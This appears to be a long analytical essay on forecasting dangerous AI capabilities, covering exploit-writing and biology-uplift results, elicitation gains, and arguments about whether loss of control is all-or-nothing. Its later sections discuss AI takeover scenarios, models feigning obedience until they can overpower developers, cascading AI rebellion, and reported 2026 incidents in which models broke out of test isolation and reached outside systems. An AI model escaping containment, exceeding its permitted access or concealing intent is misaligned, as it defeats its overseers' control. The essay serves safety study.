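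Small improvements in individual skills could still have produced the whole change, as the metric explanation implies. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 85% to 100% would raise the overall success rate from 4% to 100%. But nobody could have calculated this beforehand, because no route had been planted, so nobody knew how many steps the task required.

Sol may instead have lacked an essential skill. The institute says that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. How far Sol got in its failed runs would be good evidence on this question. Many small improvements would be the better explanation if Sol often came close and failed at different points, whereas a missing skill would be the better explanation if it always stopped at the same point.

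Evasion may be the next skill that limits models. Nobody was watching Zero Energy, so a model didn't need to hide there. On a network with an alert security team, 52% success at evading detection could matter more than the two perfect scores.

### Partial control and full control

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured how often successive Claude models could write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of it. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn these known flaws into working exploits, in a set-up without some of the browser's usual defences. It also counted partial successes, in which the model gained some control over the program but could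 not run its own code.

| Model | Partial or full success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |

Partial credit would have shown that Opus was well ahead of Sonnet, when the two looked almost equally incapable by full successes. It would not have shown how much more often Mythos Preview would go from some control to full control. Opus gained full control in 2 of the 38 attempts (5%) in which it gained at least some control, while Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 210 (86%). Someone who correctly forecast that Mythos Preview would gain at least some control in 84% of attempts, but assumed that the 5% rate would stay the same, would have expected full success in about 4% of attempts.

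Another Anthropic test graded the crashes that models caused in open-source programs on five levels of severity. From about 7,000 starting points, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and reached the highest level, full control of the program, on ten fully updated programs. The number of minor crashes was similar for Sonnet and Opus, and only a little more than doubled for Mythos Preview, the first of these models to reach the highest level.

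Average scores on broader tests changed even less. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the new model's ability to combine partial results into a complete attack. A test of separate skills can miss this ability. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so developers who considered only whether they planned to train hacking skills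 would not have expected it.

### Ahead at almost every step, but not at the end

A randomised trial in a biology laboratory produced the opposite pattern, with clear gains in partial progress and none in complete success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but were not taught the techniques.

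Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. But when the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the final step of molecular cloning. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for cloning. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

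AI appeared to help considerably when judged by the speed of the first request and not at all when judged by complete successes, but neither conclusion is secure. With nine completions in total, the data are compatible with AI making completion anything from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group's lead at so many steps is a reason to take that modest benefit seriously. If later models get cloning right, the benefit could show up in complete successes too.

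Computer-based tests made AI look much more dangerous than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a set of virology questions, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so their effects are not directly comparable. But answering questions requires none of the manual skill that laboratory work does, so AI can help novices much more with the questions while helping them little or not at all in the laboratory.

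### Which scores gave warning?

For hacking, the best warnings came from measuring progress on the dangerous task itself, over many attempts. Step counts on The Last Ones rose from model to model even among those that never finished it, and Opus 4.6 produced partial exploits two months before Mythos Preview routinely produced full ones. The large number of attempts mattered as much as the partial credit. Opus produced a full exploit in only 0.8% of attempts, so there was a 92% chance that a test with ten attempts would have found none.

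Broader measures of hacking skill showed rapid progress but not what it would lead to. In early March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) noted in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success on CyberGym had recently doubled in four months. That month Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and Mythos Preview followed in April.

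Forecasts of when models would improve were also too slow. The AI Security Institute measures models' time horizon for hacking, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected stronger models, but not so soon.

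The estimates from milestones and expert help would have given false reassurance, at least in the form that Højmark and colleagues tested. Scores close to their maximum gave almost no warning. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the institute's time-horizon tests on every attempt, so a better model could not have scored higher on them. By July the problem was widespread. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thought the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

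Harder tests give scores room to rise again, but they take time to build. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy. Its designers expected it to stay difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

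## Can abilities jump when the loss does not change?

Schaeffer and colleagues kept GPT-3's arithmetic answers fixed and changed only how they were scored. But a model's answers can also improve while the base model stays the same, through elicitation. This means getting more ability out of a trained base model by prompting, tools, further training or more computation when the model is used. The gains can be large, but they don't show up in the base model's log-loss because developers measure it before elicitation.

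### Equal loss, unequal scores

The clearest data come from Kaplan, who matched the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He made the same comparison for three Anthropic models. 机器之心 and Faisal both report his figures:

| Model | Release | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
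| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, o1's gain would have taken about two and a half years, but it took seven months.

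GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

Anthropic's scores aren't entirely neutral because, according to 机器之心, the company tests Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public one. But the public index shows the same pattern: GPT-4o scores 128.8, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1. The 90% intervals for GPT-4o and o1 are about ten points apart, so measurement error can't explain the difference.

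Two models with equal loss could still have different base models. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the Chinese company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary chatbot V3. Epoch AI scores V3, released in December 2024, at 133.1 and R1, released less than four weeks later, at 139.7.

### Why the same base model can do more

Suppose a model that has to answer 37 × 24 immediately gets it right 20% of the time. If it first writes that 37 × 20 is 740 and 37 × 4 is 148, and then adds the two, it has three easier steps to get right. At 98% per step, it succeeds 94% of the time. Asking the model to show its working would therefore raise its success rate from 20% to 94% without changing its parameters.

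All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a gain like this, just as it can exaggerate a gain from size. But partial credit on the answers given without working would not have predicted the gain. The probability of writing "888" immediately is a continuous measure, and it stays at 20% however well the model would do if it wrote out its working. To forecast the gain, a tester would have to know about written working and try it.

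Other kinds of elicitation work around different weaknesses. With a calculator, the model doesn't have to do the multiplication itself. A program that compares many attempts can pick out a good solution that the model produces only occasionally. Reinforcement learning makes the model use good habits, such as checking a result, more often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with the dramatic improvement of o1 and o3 in hard mathematics and software engineering.

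Lower loss still matters, particularly for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models could complete more tasks this way as their loss fell. This matters for safety because people can at least try to monitor reasoning that a model writes out.

### Counting the gains in training compute

People who study AI progress noticed the problem well before reasoning models existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a web browser. If the model would need five times as much training compute to reach 55% without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

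Davidson and colleagues estimated this number for techniques that other researchers had published. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant test, and some more than a twentyfold one. Four examples show how much the gains and costs varied:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
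| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on examples and ratings from people | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

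The tool-using model in the first row had 6.7 billion parameters and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on those subjects. It didn't become a better model in general. A gain of 20 from a calculator helps much less than 20 times the training compute, which would improve almost everything. Davidson and colleagues worked from other teams' results rather than their own experiments, so they put little trust in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern.

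Techniques can also reinforce each other. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) with carefully cleaned scientific text improved results on mathematics tests more than a 67-fold increase in compute would have. When the model also wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, the improvement on two of the tests was equivalent to increasing compute more than 2,000-fold. Some techniques only work once a model is large enough, so a method that fails on today's model may work on the next one. Davidson and colleagues were unsure how the gains change as models grow, or how much researchers can increase them by combining techniques.

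### How fast does ability grow at a fixed perplexity?

Kaplan compares a handful of models from two companies. Ivanov's estimate is a broader average over 19 reasoning models with public parameters. The estimated gain at a fixed loss is 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best such models improved.

The interval is wide, but zero is well outside it. The estimate changed little when Ivanov varied his method. Using models from only one company could change it more, but 52% was always within the margin of error.

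However, that yearly gain combines the effects of every change that didn't affect loss over the 18 months in which the models came out. These changes include better reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models and perhaps more practice on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore reflect skill at tests more than ability that would be useful elsewhere.

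The estimate also leaves out the effect of switching to reasoning, since all 19 models already reasoned at length. Anthropic's scores give some idea of how much the switch can add. While loss stayed at 0.279, its score rose by 2.9 points in the four months between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the next four months, when 3.7 became the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

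### Using fine-tuning to predict emergence

Researchers can use elicitation to predict an ability as well as to bring it on early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) wanted to forecast when models would first beat guessing on a task, using only models that could not yet do so. Most forecasting methods fail in this range, where scores stay flat. Like Du and colleagues, they found that the flat stretch persists on a continuous metric, both on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

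The researchers used copies saved during the training of three open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each copy on MMLU and on the school maths problems of GSM8K, first with a few solved examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on the task. Both sets of scores stayed flat and then rose, but the fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models could already do the task once fine-tuned. With more fine-tuning data, improvement began at an even higher loss. The shift was the same for models of different sizes with the same loss.

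Snell and colleagues described each curve with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score before the rise, E is the loss at which the rise begins and A is its steepness. While loss is above E, the score stays at B. They then described how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the data. To predict when a model will succeed from a prompt alone, one extends this second curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

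Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples, at 2.1 after 1,024 and at 2.0 after 256. Each fourfold cut in the data lowers that threshold by 0.1. If the pattern continues, a model given four examples in its prompt will begin to succeed at a loss of 1.7, even though no model has yet reached that loss.

On all four of the tests they used, Snell and colleagues predicted the starting point to within 0.1, and often much more closely. At a loss of 2, an error of 0.1 corresponds to roughly a doubling of model size under the 2020 scaling law. In the best cases, they could predict emergence in models trained with up to four times the computation of those they had used. Such forecasts are useful, but their range is short. Successive PaLM models differed about eightfold in size, so a forecast made from one would not have covered the next.

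The method also requires someone to name the ability and collect solved examples, often a few hundred. This is easy for school maths, but there may be few records of break-ins at well-defended companies to train on, and nobody should want to assemble examples for biological attacks. Researchers also don't know why the method works, which makes it harder to say when it will fail.

Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or creates it is an open question. Pachocki's view is that later methods mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining, which would mean that fine-tuning largely uncovers abilities. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tried to separate the two possibilities in very small networks that had to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. They froze the main body of each pretrained network, trained only its input and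 output layers, and compared the result with full fine-tuning and with an untrained network given the same treatment.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest network scored 26 with an untrained body, 45 with a frozen pretrained body and 66 after full fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore added 19 points and fine-tuning another 21. In the smallest network, fine-tuning added only 8. These networks had at most 57 million parameters outside their input layers, so the proportions may not hold for modern models. But if fine-tuning adds more to larger models, a tester who estimates its effect from a small model will underestimate its effect on a larger one.

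### Smooth curves and sudden discoveries

With a known technique, ability usually rises gradually as developers use more computing power. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. Using 100 times as much computing power per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, or about 9 percentage points per doubling. More reinforcement learning also raised the score along a nearly straight line, with half the slope.

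Someone who increases the computing 100-fold still gains all 60 points at once. In that sense, a user with a large budget can have an ability before everyone else does. Extra computing adds less on broad measures once a model already reasons at length. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing on each answer, scored between 0.3 and 3 points higher on the Epoch index than the corresponding standard models. These differences are within the margin of error.

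The switch to reasoning also raised scores over several releases rather than in a single leap. GPT-4o scored 129 in August 2024, o1-preview 136 five weeks later, o1 143 in December and o3 147 the following April. The leading scores then kept rising by about 14 points a year. nostalgebraist notes that progress at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, followed a roughly straight line both before and after it sped up. This looks like a change in the rate of progress, with a few large steps around the time of the change.

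The timing fits reinforcement learning only loosely. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, while growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, sped up in October. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who extended the old trend in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress. A scaling law for o1's reinforcement learning would not have helped, because nobody can fit one before the technique exists.

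How suddenly a discovery affects other models depends on how hard it is to use. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could ask it to think step by step as soon as researchers described the trick in 2022, although OpenAI had trained the model two years earlier. Every sufficiently large model gained the ability at once, without any developer having to release anything. Large-scale reinforcement learning spread more slowly because each company had to build its own training tasks and pay for the computing. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic got the full benefit of it about a year after OpenAI.

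### When a safety test goes out of date

A safety test measures a model together with the techniques that the testers know and have time to try. If a model fails to break into a network, the result may hold only until someone writes a better program to direct it or fine-tunes it on successful attacks. The original model hasn't changed since the test, so neither its loss nor its size gives anyone a reason to repeat the test.

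Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Suppose a developer judges that a score of 150 on the Epoch index would be dangerous, and its model scores 140. After a year of improvement at Ivanov's rate, the same base model would score about 147, with a range of 145 to 149, so a ten-point buffer would be enough. But a new technique with as large an effect as the change from GPT-4o to o1 would raise its score to 155.5. This shows why a buffer based on steady progress can fail, although the index doesn't measure danger and a particular skill such as hacking could improve by more or less than the average.

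Testers can reduce the uncertainty by working harder to draw out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, where high elicitation means carefully optimised prompts, tools and supporting programs. The gap between the forecasts roughly indicates how much a hurried test would miss. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task goes further, and the results of Snell and colleagues suggest it can reveal an ability before prompting does. Neither approach shows what a model could do with a method nobody has thought of yet. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few hundred worked solutions in the summer of 2024 would probably not have shown what large-scale reinforcement learning achieved by December.

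A developer that applies the new technique itself can test the improved model before release, provided its rules require one. A company that tested only when pretraining loss had fallen would have had no reason to test o1. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's ability after all its training, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

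Outsiders can also apply new techniques cheaply. Some of the fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than 0.01% of the original training. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so for a model of that price these methods would cost under $5,000. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for dangerous uses, test the model again and restrict it. Once the model's parameters are public, people can keep improving their own copies, and the developer can't recall those copies if a later test shows that the model is dangerous.

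## Is losing control of AI all-or-nothing?

Some routes to losing control of AI are all-or-nothing. An AI system might be able to take control from people only by completing every step of a plan. If it failed at the last step, the world might stay much as it was, but if it succeeded, the result might be impossible to undo. Partial credit makes sense when part of an answer is worth something, so for such a plan an exact-match score would be the right measure and a smooth partial-credit curve would be misleading. This is the main reply to the metric explanation from people who fear that AI will escape human control. But even on these routes the probability of disaster can rise gradually, and other routes do harm well before the end.

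### The argument in six statements

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. An AI system takes control only if it succeeds at every one of several steps, such as getting out of its developer's computers, avoiding shutdown and gaining enough resources to resist people.
2. An attempt that fails at any step does little harm.
3. A complete success is permanent.
4. Therefore exact match is the right score for this danger, and partial credit distorts it.
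5. Failed attempts and partial successes reveal little about how close a complete success is.
6. Therefore the danger can arrive without warning, however smoothly partial-credit scores improve.

A single plan may well need every step to succeed, but an AI system could have more than one plan. Three independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 27% chance that at least one works. The models that Højmark and colleagues tested in 2024 often reached the right answer by routes the testers had not laid out, and an AI system trying to get around its safeguards might do the same.

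Failed attempts could also do enormous harm. One premise of the case for concern in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Assuming this and his earlier premises were true, he gave a 40% chance that the problem would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. That leaves a 60% chance that it would stop short of a complete takeover.

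Human extinction would be permanent, but it is less clear whether smaller losses of control would be. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). That would be a catastrophe, but people might be able to disconnect machines and rebuild.

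Even if a takeover is all-or-nothing, its probability is a matter of degree. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps. A system that succeeds at each step half the time has a 0.1% chance of completing them all. At 80% per step the chance is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. On a graph of exact-match scores, 0.1% looks like zero. That difference is negligible for school arithmetic, but a 0.1% chance of ending human control is far too high. If people would accept a chance of at most 1 in 100,000, the system exceeds that limit once it succeeds at each step only about 32% of the time. Exact-match scores hardly change in this range, so partial credit is more useful, provided that testers know what the steps are.

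The argument for a danger without warning therefore rests mainly on the claim that failures reveal little.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gave the best-known defence of that claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, also published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A try is critical if the system is capable enough that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills them.

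He also doubts that the lessons from weaker systems will carry over. Greater intelligence gives a system new options, and some problems may not appear until it has them. For example, a system cannot act on a real opportunity to overpower its developers until it has one. An AI system with goals of its own would also have reason to behave well until it was nearly certain that it could overpower them.

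This could produce a jump that doesn't come from the scoring. Suppose an AI system values taking control at 100, remaining an obedient assistant at 60, and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If successive versions have chances of 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, the first three never try and the fourth always does. The chance of a takeover goes from zero to 65% in one step, although ability rose by the same ten points each time. A continuous metric would show the steady gain in ability, but someone watching only for bad behaviour would see none before the fourth version.

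The example assumes that the system judges its own chances accurately. If its estimates could be wrong by up to 50 percentage points, it would make some attempts when its true chance of success was only just over 10%, and nearly nine in ten of those would fail, giving people plenty of warning. If its estimates were wrong by at most 20 points, it would make no attempt until its true chance was above 40%, so people could start learning from failed attempts only once the risk was already high. The researcher Sam Marks expects something closer to the first case, because AI systems may try to deceive people before they are competent at it.

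The example also assumes that an unaligned system would seek power and plan for it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), points out that alignment can fail in less dangerous ways that people could survive and correct, such as a system cheating to score well in training or pursuing its task clumsily. One of the main points in dispute is therefore how often failed alignment would produce a system that patiently plans to gain power.

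### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone and people can still correct it, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try.

In reviews, Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the book relies on a sudden jump in AI's abilities from manageable to overwhelming. If ability grows in small steps, people should have many chances to learn from systems only slightly weaker than the first really dangerous one.

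Yudkowsky rejects this reading in his 2026 essay. One of his examples is the fall of France in 1940. The German invasion was continuous, since the army crossed the border one battalion after another. French commanders had expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attack for at least three days, long enough to bring up their own troops. The Germans got through faster, and France couldn't rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. Yudkowsky concludes that gradual change gives no second try if damage happens faster than it can be repaired.

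His other examples concern space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could fix later faults. In 1982 an update for the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have corrected the mistake. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993, probably because fuel vapour had leaked during its 11-month flight. Engineers had tested on Earth and knew the relevant physics, but their tests didn't reproduce those exact conditions. Yudkowsky compares a method of correcting AI systems to Viking's antenna because it helps a great deal with other faults but can't be relied on to fix a fault in the method itself.

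In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is only one critical try but expects people to learn a lot before it. He sees no need for a drastic leap from weak to strong systems, because developers can keep training for alignment as ability gradually increases. He also rejects the idea that self-improvement is a crucial threshold for AI systems, since they will get better at it gradually.

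A calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose there are ten steps in ability from a harmless system to an overwhelming one, and alignment has a 95% chance of working at each. If people can see and repair any failure in the first eight systems, only the last two are critical, and the chance of avoiding a critical failure is about 90%. If a failure at any step stays hidden and carries over into later systems, all ten are critical, and the chance is about 60%. Small steps help in the first case because the failures are visible, but making the steps smaller would not help in the second.

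In comments on Yudkowsky's essay, his defenders say that critics answer the wrong question. They say he accepts that people can learn *something* from weaker systems, but denies that they will learn *enough*. One compares this to an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent and is told that selling paintings brings in money. This is fair, but it means that the argument from a single critical try can't settle the matter without an estimate of how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which Yudkowsky's historical examples don't provide.

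Having only one try doesn't necessarily make failure likely either. Carlsmith (2024) notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost never is. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay observe that both sides in a war may have only one try, yet one of them wins.

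But Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity to resist. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more hopeful and proposes many independent safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned system. In the ten-step example, the aim would be to make hidden failures visible.

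### One AI system or many

An AI takeover need not depend on one system. Carlsmith considers when AI would have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. One system might be able to take over by itself, or several might by coordinating. Many systems might also each seize some power without coordinating, over a short or a long period, until people had none left.

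He thinks it is plausible to prevent any single system from gaining such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But people would probably rely on other AI systems for this, for example to defend networks against an AI hacker, and the defence would disappear if those systems joined the attacker. Uncoordinated seizures of power are easier to handle when they are spread out. If two systems escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going, but a gap of a few days might be too short.

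Carlsmith also describes how one AI system's rebellion could lead others to join, because success now looks more likely or because they fear what people will do next. A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how abrupt this can be. Applied to 100 AI systems, the model might have one that will rebel by itself, another that will rebel if at least one other has, another if at least two have, and so on up to 99. Each rebellion then triggers the next until all 100 systems have rebelled. But if the system that needed to see one other rebel were slightly more cautious and needed to see two, only the first system would rebel.

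The two groups are almost identical, and their average willingness to rebel differs by one hundredth of a step. Even with a precise measurement of that average, a tester could not tell whether to expect a lone failure or a complete takeover. The threshold comes from how the systems respond to one another, so giving each system partial credit would not remove it.

Surviving one critical try doesn't end the danger, since a developer may build something stronger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the risk per try must therefore fall quickly, or the chance of surviving every try shrinks towards zero. If the chances of disaster on successive tries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving nine tries is 10%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving nine is 55%, and it never falls below 50%, however many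 tries follow.

### Five routes to disaster

The routes that people worry about differ in what happens when they are only partly complete:

| Route | Partial success | Harm at that stage | Can people reverse it? | Does it give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by coordinated AI systems | Some systems rebel and the rest do not | Possibly severe | Perhaps, if enough systems stay loyal | Only if some act too soon |
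| Escape from a developer's systems | Internet access, or a break-in elsewhere | Usually limited so far | Yes, if people can stop every copy | Yes, if monitors notice |
| Engineered pandemic | Failed laboratory work, or an outbreak that dies out | From none to severe | They may stop the outbreak but cannot undo the deaths | Often not, if work fails in private |
| Cyberattack | Access to some machines or data | Yes, often in proportion | Mostly, but not the loss of secrets | Usually, once somebody detects it |
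| Gradual loss of human influence | People lose their say in some institutions | Yes, often alongside benefits | Probably early on, perhaps not later | Yes, but the signs are ambiguous |

The all-or-nothing argument fits cyberattacks least well. An intruder who reaches a tenth of a company's machines can already steal or destroy a lot. ABC News describes an attack in which hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Each break-in may succeed or fail, but the total harm depends on how many succeed and what the hackers find. Repeated attempts make the harm build up more gradually. An attack on a power grid could be an exception if one failure overloaded the next part of the network and the blackout spread.

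Making a biological weapon is closer to all-or-nothing. Somebody who completes most of the laboratory work but cannot produce a working pathogen has harmed nobody. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with AI was ahead on 21 of 22 steps but had no more complete successes than the other group. After a release, the harm varies in degree, since an outbreak may infect ten people or a billion. There is also a real threshold, because an outbreak grows only if each case infects more than one other person on average.

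Failed biological attacks can give little warning. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not learn that it was anthrax until after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the subway in 1995. AI companies may sometimes detect an attempt earlier, though only if it involves models they run themselves. ABC News reports that Anthropic blocked the use of its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

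People could also lose control even if no AI system rebels or wants power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Losing control in one area can also speed up its loss in another, as when companies that employ few people use their wealth to change the law.

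A partial-credit metric suits this process well, because people's influence changes at each stage. But the loss could still be permanent, since a population that has gradually lost most of its economic and political power may have no way to get it back. People may also welcome many of the stages, because cheaper goods and better services would come with them. The trend could therefore be visible for decades without anyone agreeing that it was a warning.

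The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Decisive risks involve a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risks build up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer networks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until a further shock makes it collapse, possibly abruptly. Similarly, a bridge that loses a few bolts a year carries traffic normally until a lorry brings it down. An inspector who counted only collapses would record no change before then. Counting bolts would be better, but the inspector would also need to know how many the bridge could lose.

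### The incidents of 2026

Escape is the route with the most evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. ABC News reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and that Meta described a similar case in August.

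OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. It now aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were to pause the activity.

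*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases on 16 September. Four days later, a research model that should have had only a stored copy of the web gained access to the live internet during training and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That was five times as long as the August rule allowed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

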